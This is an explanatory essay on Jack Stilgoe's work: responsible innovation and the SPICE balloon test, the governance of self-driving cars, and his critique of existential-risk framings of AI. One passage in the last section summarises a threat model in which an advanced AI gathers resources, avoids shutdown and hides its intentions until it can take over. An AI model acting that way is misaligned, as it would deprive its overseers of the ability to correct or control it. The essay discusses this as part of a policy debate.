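# Jack Stilgoe on responsible innovation, AI risk and public control of AI

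## Responsible innovation and the geoengineering project that tested it

Jack Stilgoe is professor of science and technology policy at University College London (UCL), where he studies how societies govern technologies that are still taking shape. According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he worked first at UCL, then at the think tank Demos on involving the public in science, and then at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, where he ran the study behind its report *The Scientific Century*. At the University of Exeter he held a research fellowship under Richard Owen, an environmental scientist turned policy scholar. There he, Owen and the sociologist Phil Macnaghten wrote the framework for responsible innovation for which Stilgoe is best known. He then returned to UCL, and his later subjects include self-driving cars and AI. The University of Cambridge's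 profile *Jack Stilgoe* also lists him in the leadership team of the UK's responsible AI programme, a £31 million effort funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

Responsible innovation is a body of ideas about how people outside a laboratory can influence the work inside it, and about what scientists and their funders owe to the future they help to make. It took shape in the 2000s and early 2010s, after public fights over genetically modified crops and during quieter arguments about nanotechnology. Its best-known trial was a geoengineering project that involved a balloon, a hose and water.

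### Why acting early is hard

The framework addresses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Asbestos fits the pattern. British factory inspectors reported harm from the dust in 1898, when the industry was small. By the time Britain banned the last uses in 1999, the material was in roofs, pipes and schools all over the country. Stilgoe (2015) points out in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* that the harm was not a surprise, since people had foreseen the danger and ignored it for a century.

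So better forecasting would not have been enough. Good forecasts are often unavailable, because a technology's effects depend on what people do with it, and research tends to raise new uncertainties as it settles old ones. Forecasts can also do harm. If a committee asks what should happen once aircraft are spraying particles into the stratosphere, people start to treat the spraying as a fact to plan around. Stilgoe calls this "speculative ethics", a term from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, and thinks it has helped make geoengineering seem inevitable.

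Collingridge thought control was possible, though readers remember his dilemma better than his answer to it. He wanted technologies that people could still correct, and he looked for what makes them hard to change. Later scholars use the term "anticipatory governance" for trying to govern without being able to predict, by considering several possible futures, keeping options open, and revising the plan as evidence comes in.

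### What the framework asks

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) defines responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in ...". Stilgoe prefers "care" to Collingridge's "control" because nobody can steer a technology as exactly as "control" suggests.

Research already had rules. Ethics committees protect study participants, risk assessments examine whether a procedure could hurt someone or damage the surroundings, and liability law determines who should pay for harm after it occurs. None of these makes anyone responsible for asking whether a technology is worth making, yet the public starts with roughly that question. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, cite a large British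 dialogue on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, in which people's questions for scientists ranged from "What is the purpose?" to "How do you know you are right?"

Interviewed for *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016), Owen contrasted responsible innovation with liability, saying "you can't rely on constructs of responsibility that look back". Murphy and colleagues noticed that shared, forward-looking responsibility avoids the subject of blame, so scientists and funders can comfortably accept it. It also makes it harder to say afterwards who failed.

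Anticipation, one of the framework's four dimensions, means asking what else might happen, including effects that nobody intends. Researchers can do this through scenarios, horizon scanning and technology assessment (the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences). The aim is to widen the range of futures that they take seriously. A team can easily add a paragraph of imagined harms to the end of a grant application without achieving this, and if the paragraph takes the technology's arrival for granted, it narrows that range.

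Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions, especially the convenient one that scientists produce knowledge while others worry about its use. Stilgoe and colleagues want scientists to "blur the boundary between their role responsibilities and wider, moral responsibilities", and to do it in public. Training, codes of conduct, and social scientists or ethicists working inside laboratories all help. But reflection leaves few traces, so it is easy to fake. An organisation can publish a code and send its staff to a workshop without changing how they work.

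Inclusion concerns who gets a say, and how early. Citizens' juries, focus groups and lay members on expert committees bring outsiders in, and upstream engagement does so while the aims of research are still open. Several governments have run serious public debates on new technologies, but Stilgoe complains that policy and research mostly continued as if the debates had not happened.

The framework then depends on responsiveness, the capacity to change course because of what the other three dimensions reveal. Funders can build it in through moratoriums, standards, rules on patents, or stage-gates, which are checkpoints where a project must satisfy reviewers before it continues. A stage-gate is only a formality if every project passes it.

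### The balloon test

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project on one form of geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate to reduce global warming. This form imitates the cooling effect of volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, when sulphur dioxide formed a haze that cooled the Earth by about half a degree for roughly two years. SPICE's engineers wanted to know whether a balloon could hold up a hose that would deliver particles to the height of that haze. For a first test, they planned to float a tethered helium balloon one kilometre up and pump a few dozen litres of water through the hose. The water would come out as mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. According to *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* (2020), the test was partly meant to check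 how well computer models predicted the movement of the balloon and hose.

The project came out of a "sandpit", a five-day event in March 2010 at which researchers, many of them strangers, collaborated and competed for funding. Only two social scientists took part. One academic told Murphy and colleagues that ethics came up at the start, got lost, and returned "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main funder of applied science, then decided that the balloon would have to pass a stage-gate.

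Owen developed the criteria and Macnaghten chaired the panel, which met on 15 June 2011. With him sat another sociologist, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner. The SPICE team had to show that:

1. it had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptable;
2. the test complied with the relevant regulations;
3. it had a clear way of explaining what the project was and what it was for;
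4. it had described possible applications and impacts, and had a way to keep reviewing them;
5. it had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

The first two are ordinary risk regulation, and the panel was satisfied with both. Its verdict was "pass pending", and it asked for more work on the other three: a better communication plan, a review of the wider risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering, and engagement with outside groups, including critics.

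Those involved seem to have disagreed about what that meant. One panel member told Murphy and colleagues that failing a single criterion was supposed to stop the whole test, which created pressure to avoid the word "fail". Matt Watson, the Bristol volcanologist who led SPICE, wrote on his blog the next day that the team had passed, subject to some further effort. In September the two universities and one of the funders announced that the test would probably take place within months, and cited the stage-gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly. In November Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* that the project was still under review. Another panel member had a more basic doubt, because he had expected to judge a geoengineering technology and instead found himself judging whether a balloon would float.

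By then SPICE was in the newspapers, and an international coalition of campaign groups had written to the British energy secretary to object. The funders postponed the test while the team consulted. The team held 29 interviews (12 with campaign and humanitarian groups, 11 with scientists, six with others) and a workshop for 15 people. Stilgoe and colleagues, two of whom were SPICE researchers, do not claim that this sample represents the public. Critics and scientists largely agreed that the test was harmless but still contentious. One interviewee said that "the purpose was the problem".

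A patent application filed before the project began made things worse. It covered balloon technology of this kind and named two SPICE researchers as inventors, although they did not own the rights. To some interviewees, the test now looked like a step towards a product. Watson cancelled it in May 2012, according to the 2013 paper, though Murphy and colleagues date the decision to October. The team cited gaps in the governance of geoengineering and uncertainty over intellectual property, and the panel did not meet again.

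The framework seems to have been partly responsible for the decision. The University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study written to demonstrate the impact of Owen's research, quotes a funder's letter saying that the decision was "made in part as a response to their reviews" under the framework. The stage-gate gave EPSRC a reason to hold the test back. It also sent the scientists out to talk to their critics, which an ethics committee would not have done (the universities' committees had approved the test). But the campaigners and the patent might have stopped the balloon anyway, and none of the five criteria mentioned ownership.

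SPICE is also a weaker test of the framework than it looks. It is now used to illustrate the four dimensions in the 2013 paper, but those dimensions came partly out of the SPICE experience. Also, until Murphy and colleagues did their interviews, the only critical accounts came from people who had been involved.

### Small experiments with large meanings

Stilgoe spent three years with the SPICE scientists. His resulting book, *Experiment Earth* (2015), is about experiments like theirs, which matter socially even though their physical effects are trivial.

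It mainly criticises the idea of a threshold, which several researchers proposed after SPICE to keep small experiments out of politics. The lawyer Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith suggested banning experiments above a certain level of environmental effect and allowing them freely below a lower one. The climate scientist Alan Robock would have drawn the line between indoor and outdoor research. Stilgoe objects that SPICE would have fallen below any plausible physical limit, yet it still caused an argument because people were reacting to where the research might lead. He also doubts that the line between indoor and outdoor research matters much. The modeller Ken Caldeira ran computer simulations expecting to show that geoengineering was a bad idea and was surprised to find that it seemed to work. Simulation results like his did a great deal to turn geoengineering into a serious proposal.

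Some of the fiercest criticism of SPICE came from other geoengineering researchers. Keith called it misguided because its only goal was to make delivery a little cheaper, and delivery was "already cheap". In Stilgoe's reading, however, SPICE made the technology look less inevitable by bringing in engineers who treated cost and feasibility as open questions. Most researchers in the field were taking both as settled and studying the effects on the climate.

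Stilgoe proposes collective experimentation instead of thresholds. Any real use of geoengineering would be an experiment, since there is no second Earth to compare with. He therefore treats research and deployment as parts of one social experiment and asks who should help design it. He wants scientists to earn a social licence to experiment by being open about their intentions as well as their safety data, but he does not conclude that every small test needs heavier regulation.

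This argument is persuasive about why the thresholds would fail but much less developed on what should replace them. If a harmless test can be objectionable because of the future it points to, somebody still has to decide when there has been enough discussion for it to go ahead. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo also acknowledge an awkward incentive for researchers to avoid the word "geoengineering". E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud experiment that ran at about the same time and was clearly relevant to geoengineering, attracted less attention because it did not use the word. SPICE lost its balloon test because it was open about its purpose. Lempert (2016), in *Experiment Earth, Responsible Innovation in Geoengineering by Jack Stilgoe*, reviewed the book together with Keith's *A Case for Climate Engineering* and found both informative, but wrote that they "do not instill confidence that they have solved it".

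### From research councils to AI

Funders adopted the framework quickly. EPSRC made responsible innovation part of its research policy in autumn 2013, changing anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness to "anticipate, reflect, engage, act", or AREA. The University of Exeter also reports that Britain's innovation agency, then called the Technology Strategy Board, made responsible innovation a funding criterion in a synthetic biology competition, with a dedicated panel to judge it. According to the university, the framework also influenced the European Commission's version, "responsible research and innovation".

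AI researchers have since adapted the framework. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) extends it to scientists who use AI in their own work. The paper argues that the original dimensions dealt with the direction of research, whereas generative AI disrupts how researchers judge one another, share credit and train their successors. It proposes that responsiveness should mean varying requirements by a researcher's career stage and way of using AI. Anticipation becomes monitoring, with one set of indicators for compliance and another for effects. This gives institutions a scheme they could carry out, which a general instruction to anticipate does not. But indicators only detect what has already started to happen, and anticipation was meant to come earlier.

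Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, applies reflexivity to people who work at AI companies. She proposes an interactive story about technology and international politics, in which an AI system adapts the plot to each player's choices and at the end assigns the player one of about ten "archetypes". Colleagues then discuss the archetypes in a workshop of an hour at most. The proposal has no results yet. Reis acknowledges that her users have little time, that their employers may discourage this sort of reflection, and that critics have found earlier responsible innovation toolkits ineffective.

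The most serious objection is that the framework has little force where companies and countries are racing. EPSRC could hold the balloon back because it was paying for the project. No research council has that power over a company that raises its own billions. Inglesant (2025), who teaches responsible innovation, wrote in *Responsible AI* that the AI boom threatens to run "like a steamroller" over it. He pointed to a British government plan to be "on the side of innovators" and to the $500 billion Stargate project for AI infrastructure in the United States.

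Stilgoe has often met the argument that China or South Korea will build the technology anyway, so a government may as well go with the flow. When it came up in an interview with Koch, in *Responsible Innovation in a Messy World*, he replied, "Well, whose flow?" He argues that a path looks inevitable because people forget the alternatives that somebody turned down. In his view, policymakers who want AI because everyone else is doing it lack imagination, and would do better to ask how to weaken the control that three or four companies have over it. He cites Britain as a country that made a difference by holding an ethical debate on in vitro fertilisation and then regulating it in its own way.

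The example is a good one, but it supports binding law, which is stronger than the framework. British fertility clinics follow the rules because Parliament passed a law in 1990 and set up an authority that can refuse a licence. Stilgoe is right that the direction of a technology is a choice, but reflexivity alone gives a company no reason to move more slowly than its rivals.

The second complaint is that the terms are vague, which Murphy and colleagues document well. They also recognize that vague terms let engineers, sociologists and funding officials work together without first agreeing on everything. Owen was relaxed about EPSRC's new vocabulary, saying that the council "felt more comfortable" with it and that the substance had survived. Perhaps it had, though "engage" can mean telling people about a project, and "inclusion" is harder to read that way. The "pass pending" verdict shows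 when vagueness stops being useful. It kept everyone on good terms in June, but by November the scientists' side and the panel's chair had published incompatible accounts of it.

Critics of Stilgoe's framework also fear that it will become box-ticking, which can happen even when the people involved are sincere. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) describe this process in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, though they were not studying his framework. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for detecting and preventing human trafficking. The interviewees often held real ethical commitments, but institutional routines narrowed some concerns and postponed others, so only some of what worried people reached the design.

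Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten warned in 2012 that the European version of responsible innovation could become "a new label for business-as-usual" or a way to make policies already decided easier to introduce. In their 2013 framework, they responded that the four dimensions have to work together, so a public dialogue or a foresight exercise has little value unless an institution is prepared to act on it. Stilgoe holds funders to the same standard. He told Koch that many use "grand challenges" such as climate change to justify what they already do, and he looks at whether their spending matches their stated priorities.

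## Self-driving cars and the question of who learns from machine learning

Stilgoe later turned to self-driving cars, whose developers did not depend on a research council for money. They tested prototypes on public roads and sold early versions to customers. The cars relied on machine learning, in which software works out rules from many examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Stilgoe wanted to know who was learning besides the software. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), he defines social learning as the way "society and its institutions make sense of novelty" and examines how well it worked after one fatal crash.

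### The Florida crash

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was travelling along a highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers, keeps pace with traffic and can brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A truck crossed in front of him, and neither Brown nor the car braked. The car hit the white trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and passed underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown.

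The car's records showed that Brown had used Autopilot for all but two and a half minutes of a 40-minute journey. His hands were off the wheel for 37 minutes. He touched it eight times in response to warnings, and once went six minutes without touching it. Investigators calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck.

Two federal agencies investigated the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, looked for a defect in the car. It confirmed that the automatic emergency braking system had neither warned Brown nor applied the brakes. But the system was designed for rear-end collisions, not for a truck crossing the road. In January 2017 the agency closed the case without finding a pattern of defects and advised drivers to read their manuals.

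Stilgoe calls this a missed opportunity. The agency assessed the components in one half of its report and the distracted driver in the other, but the danger came from the two together, because people stop watching a system that works nearly all the time. Tesla had also changed the software over the air since the crash, so the agency was judging a version that was no longer on the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, went further. Its September 2017 report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Good Morning America quoted the NTSB's chairman as saying that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway"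 to look away.

The board knew so much about what Brown's hands were doing because Tesla chose to cooperate, and a Tesla engineer helped the investigators extract and interpret the data. Even with this help, they could establish that the system had not detected the truck, but not why. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and the industry shares the lessons of each crash. Tesla, unlike most carmakers, did not follow NHTSA's guidance on similar recorders for cars.

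Teslas send driving data to the company, which uses it to improve the software in all of them. Other carmakers, regulators and pedestrians learn only what Tesla decides to publish. Stilgoe calls this the "privatization of learning". Tesla said its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016, but its report to California's regulator for that year covered only four test cars and 550 miles.

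NHTSA used Tesla's data to calculate that crashes had fallen by 40% with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, BuzzFeed News reported in *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation*. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued for the underlying data and reported in 2019 that most of the cars had gaps in their mileage records. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up.

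In March 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver, the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot and the system's design, and added that Tesla had failed to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was built for. NHTSA, the agency that could order recalls, took years to reach a similar view. An investigation it closed in 2024 found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. Stilgoe's reading of the 2016 crash has held up well.

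### What "autonomous" leaves out

Stilgoe broadened the argument in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020), a short book on what governments should do about new technologies while companies are still developing them. In a review of the book, *Let us take over!*, Bornschlegl (2020) recalled that Uber, Waymo and Tesla had promised year after year that self-driving cars would arrive soon. Stilgoe objects to the promise itself, because the word "autonomous" suggests a robot that replaces the driver and changes nothing else, when the car also needs legible lane markings, up-to-date maps, data from other cars and pedestrians who behave predictably.

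In his 2018 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Stilgoe tells of a Volvo executive who took the mayor of Los Angeles for a ride in a prototype. When the car lost its way, the executive joked that the city needed to paint its roads, which implied that the public should pay for the markings the car needed. The American motor industry had shifted the burden to the public on a larger scale in the 1920s, when it persuaded cities to reorganise their streets around cars and people who crossed in the wrong place became "jaywalkers".

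In an interview for the Wilson Center's *Smart Infrastructure for Smart Cars*, Stilgoe warned that streets rebuilt for self-driving cars could shut out alternatives in the same way. He pointed out that governments were already making different choices. Singapore was willing to plan neighbourhoods around the technology, and Chinese state companies were developing roads and vehicles together, while many American developers had given up on new infrastructure.

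Stilgoe wants the state to help shape self-driving technology instead of waiting to regulate a finished product. It could start with people who cannot drive, or places with hardly any transport, and ask what vehicles they need and who should own them. Otherwise the rich get the technology first and everyone else has to hope that it eventually reaches them. Udo Pesch, reviewing the book in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, thought that most scholars of innovation would find its insights familiar. Putting them into practice is harder because a government that helps to design a technology may become reluctant to find fault with it, and Stilgoe's remedy of closer collaboration with companies does not obviously reduce that risk.

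The 2018 essay was more specific, calling for compulsory data-sharing, early work on common standards, and approval before release, as the American drug regulator requires. The idea of prior approval came from David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University. The magazine's next issue carried a reply from Carnegie Mellon. *How Driverless Cars Think* agreed with most of the essay but called for more attention to two points.

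The reply's first point was that a car's safety depends on where it drives. A regulator can learn little from a million miles without an accident unless the test roads resemble the roads where the car will work, and with deep neural networks it is hard to know which resemblances matter. The reply therefore proposed that developers disclose how they use test results to predict performance on real streets, with evidence that the method works. Its second point was that developers build values into the car. They can design it always to obey the law or always to drive as safely as possible, but it cannot do both when all the surrounding traffic is speeding. The reply thus proposed documents that a regulator could demand in order to answer Stilgoe's question, "Safe enough for what?"

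### What a low crash rate can establish

Between 2019 and 2021 Stilgoe and his team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. He found two ways of talking about safety.

Stilgoe calls the first "safety-in-numbers". On this view, human drivers are dangerous, so a company only has to accumulate enough miles with few enough crashes to show that its cars are safe. Google once promised its engineers large bonuses for completing 101,000 self-driving miles. Several interviewees were unimpressed by such totals, and one remarked that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert would not help him in London.

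Safety-by-design was more common among engineers who had worked on other dangerous machines. They assume the system will kill someone and look for how it could happen, so they restrict the car to roads and weather it can handle, build in backups, and insist that a named person sign off the system. One engineer said that nobody could sign off a neural network that ran all the way from the camera to the steering wheel, and that such a system would never drive on public roads. An AI specialist disagreed, arguing that people accept vaccines on statistical evidence even though vaccines are not fully understood either.

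The specialist was right about the roads, since Tesla has used roughly this kind of network in customers' cars since 2024. But the comparison with vaccines also supports the other side, because a vaccine goes through staged trials and an outside regulator examines the results before anyone can sell it.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. If a self-driving fleet is exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a death is e^(−1.09*m*). That chance is still 34% after 100 million miles, so a clean record at that point proves very little. It falls to 5% only at about 275 million miles, which was RAND's figure for showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. After each major software update, it is also unclear whether the earlier miles still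 count.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. Even then an average can mislead, as in this invented fleet:

| Roads | Miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide suburban roads | 90 million | 90 | 45 |
| Crowded city centre | 10 million | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 million | 130 | 105 |

The fleet has 19% fewer crashes overall than human drivers would have had on the same roads, but 50% more in the city centre. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure while expanding into places where its cars crash more often than human drivers would. Neither figure measures who gets hurt or who benefits, which is why Stilgoe adds the technology's purpose as a third concern alongside its performance and design.

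### What the public wants

Stilgoe played a small but direct part in British policy on self-driving vehicles. He helped to design, run and report on a public dialogue for the Department for Transport in 2018 and 2019, in which 150 people in five places discussed the vehicles over three weekends. Participants were open to the technology if certain conditions were met, including wide access to its benefits, clear accountability and new regulatory bodies.

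Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021 for *Driverless Futures?*, a project that Stilgoe led. They found that 52% thought the technology should be developed, but 58% would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle and 55% would be uncomfortable sharing the road with one. Most respondents (61%) said the vehicles should either be "much safer than the safest human driver" or never cause a serious collision, and 92% wanted investigators to have all the data after a collision. The respondents came from an online panel, so these figures are not precise estimates for the whole population.

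Tennant and colleagues put much the same questions to 1,890 Americans in early 2022 and found slightly warmer attitudes, with 58% in favour of development and 53% uncomfortable about riding. They argue in both reports that more information and exposure will not solve the problem of trust. The American evidence for this is thin. They recruited 152 people from around Phoenix, where driverless taxis already operated, but just over half had not seen or heard of the service and only three had used it. The survey can show that people were wary before riding, but it provides almost no evidence of how they feel after a few months of uneventful rides.

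### From Tempe to London

In November 2017 Stilgoe appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*. Maynard lived in Tempe, Arizona, where Google and Uber were testing self-driving cars, and was excited about them. Stilgoe called Tempe "an easy case" because of its sunshine, orderly roads and well-behaved pedestrians. He said nobody could take that technology to central London "and expect it to do the same job".

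Even Tempe proved difficult for self-driving cars. Four months later, an Uber test car there killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did much better. It expanded from the Phoenix suburbs into San Francisco and Los Angeles, and by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

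That is strong evidence, and it weakens one of Stilgoe's arguments. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a journalist to "do the bloody math" on lives saved, and Stilgoe answered that averages leave out legitimate concerns about fairness, control and trust. He is right, but a reduction of this size is a large public benefit, and delaying it would also lead to deaths. However, 127 million miles is still too few to establish whether the cars reduce deaths.

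Waymo's record also owes much to the practices that Stilgoe's safety engineers recommended. The company maps its cities in detail, keeps its cars inside fixed areas and gives them several kinds of sensor. Its crash counts are also more convincing now that outsiders can check them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles instead of relying on them to volunteer the information.

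Investigators could not rely on the goodwill of Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Waymo's dependence on infrastructure was clearest in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and many of its cars stopped in the street. The company explained that the cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but had sent so many requests for confirmation to its remote staff that a backlog built up.

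Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London in 2026, and it began by testing cars there with trained specialists behind the wheel. Wayve, a British company that had been testing on London's roads for years, was preparing a trial with Uber. So Stilgoe was right that nobody could simply ship the Arizona product over, though the need for local mapping and testing seems more likely to delay the move than prevent it. Waymo's American averages cannot show how safe its cars are in London, for the reason the invented fleet illustrates.

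The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which governs these cars in Great Britain, meets several of Stilgoe's demands. It requires vehicles to pass a test before they may legally drive themselves. A company is responsible for how each one drives, and it commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find lessons instead of assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The Act also bans marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself, which is why German and Californian regulators objected to the name "Autopilot". Most of this came out of a long review by the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, so the resemblance to Stilgoe's advice doesn't prove that he influenced the Act.

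The Act falls short of what he and his respondents asked for in two ways. It sets the standard at "careful and competent human drivers", which is above the average driver but below what 61% of the British sample wanted. It also mostly regulates the services that companies choose to offer. Ministers deciding on a permit for a driverless taxi or bus must consider what they would learn from it about serving older and disabled passengers, but the Act does not require anyone to run a service where transport is worst.

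In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026 and planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. This order makes some sense because officials can learn from the pilots before they finish the rules. It also means the first companies on the road will supply much of the experience that officials use to write those rules.

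## The case against framing AI as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then, Stilgoe had been objecting to framing AI as an existential risk for more than five years.

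Stilgoe has made the objection piecemeal, in interviews, articles, a radio programme and a survey. It combines a claim about who should decide with a claim about how likely catastrophe is. The two claims need separate treatment because AI's makers could be right about the danger and still be the wrong people to decide what to do about it.

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, summarises the view that Stilgoe opposes. On this view, people could build a machine that far exceeds them in the abilities needed to take over the world, perhaps fairly soon. Unless its makers solve alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims they intend, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and hide its intentions until it was strong enough. Much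 of the work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, addresses this possibility.

### Who defines the danger

Stilgoe set out the first parts of his argument in November 2017 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks. He objected to the word "risk" because it directs attention to technology going wrong, when technology that works also benefits some people more than others, usually the powerful. Maynard, the other guest, was willing to call inequality a risk too. Stilgoe thought this missed that society gets to discuss the risks while innovators privately decide who will benefit. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends could put thousands of people out of work and still count as a success for alignment.

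Stilgoe also argued that scientists who gather to assess a risk tend to describe it in ways that call for a scientific solution. He noticed that the answer proposed for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, was usually "more AI not less AI", delivered by engineers instead of politicians. He gave one exception, the campaign against autonomous weapons, which demanded action from the people who control armed forces.

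That was a fair description of 2017. Häggström, who is sympathetic to AI safety, recalls that people in the field long avoided calling for a slowdown because they feared looking like Luddites. But in March 2023 the institute that had interviewed Stilgoe published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argued in a commentary for the think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

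The fear of extinction has become one of the main arguments for less AI, and some people who make it want politicians to act. But Stilgoe's complaint still applies to the companies. As Häggström notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction and then kept racing to develop AI.

### Alarm bells and Asilomar

Stilgoe (2023) discussed these warnings from AI's makers in a June article for Research Professional News. He credited Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just resigned from Google, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with speaking out when they did not have to. He wrote that they had "rung important alarm bells", but that alarm bells "do not tell us what to do next".

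He drew a historical comparison with genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed guidelines for resuming the work. Scientists often cite the meeting as a milestone in responsible innovation, but Stilgoe points out that the researchers who would have to follow the rules also set the agenda. Senator Ted Kennedy complained at the time that they were making public policy and "making it in private". A 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI was more inclusive, but in Stilgoe's view it produced weak and speculative principles that did little to change the technology.

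The original meeting led to firmer rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the scientists it funded but not private companies. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made Harvard and MIT delay the riskier experiments while a panel of residents examined them. Self-regulation can therefore be a first step towards public rules, provided that somebody outside the profession then acts.

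Stilgoe hoped Britain would do this for AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had just announced an international summit, and Stilgoe thought he was right to try to lead a debate on standards, since Britain would never win a technological arms race. He wanted the summit to hear from people whose work and lives AI was likely to disrupt, as well as from scientists and entrepreneurs. The summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and concentrated on the most capable models. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. But ministers from the United States, China and many other countries took part, so governments had a role they had lacked at Asilomar.

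Three years later, OpenAI made a proposal that allows a direct test of Stilgoe's comparison. At the end of November 2026, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on a series of limits and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Within days, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

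The proposal goes further than the warnings of 2023 because it says what to do next and would mean less AI, at least until the safeguards are ready. But the companies would be agreeing on their own limits, and this exchange was between two of them about a technical measure. Stilgoe would presumably ask who decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. The proposal would look much less like Asilomar if a government could set the limit and enforce it on a company that disagreed.

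### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

In his 2023 article, Stilgoe also called science-fiction scenarios "a useful displacement activity" for avoiding present dangers, such as biased, unreliable and unaccountable decisions by AI systems. Häggström cites Stilgoe's 2024 essay in *Science*, *Technological risks are not the end of the world*, for the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

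Häggström replies that this assumes a fixed supply of attention. Worry about extinction might make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and some of that interest could go to bias or privacy. He cites an analysis by Grunewald that found attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the 2023 warnings. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Häggström grants that neither study is conclusive.

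Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later ran three larger experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people online, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. They showed participants five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

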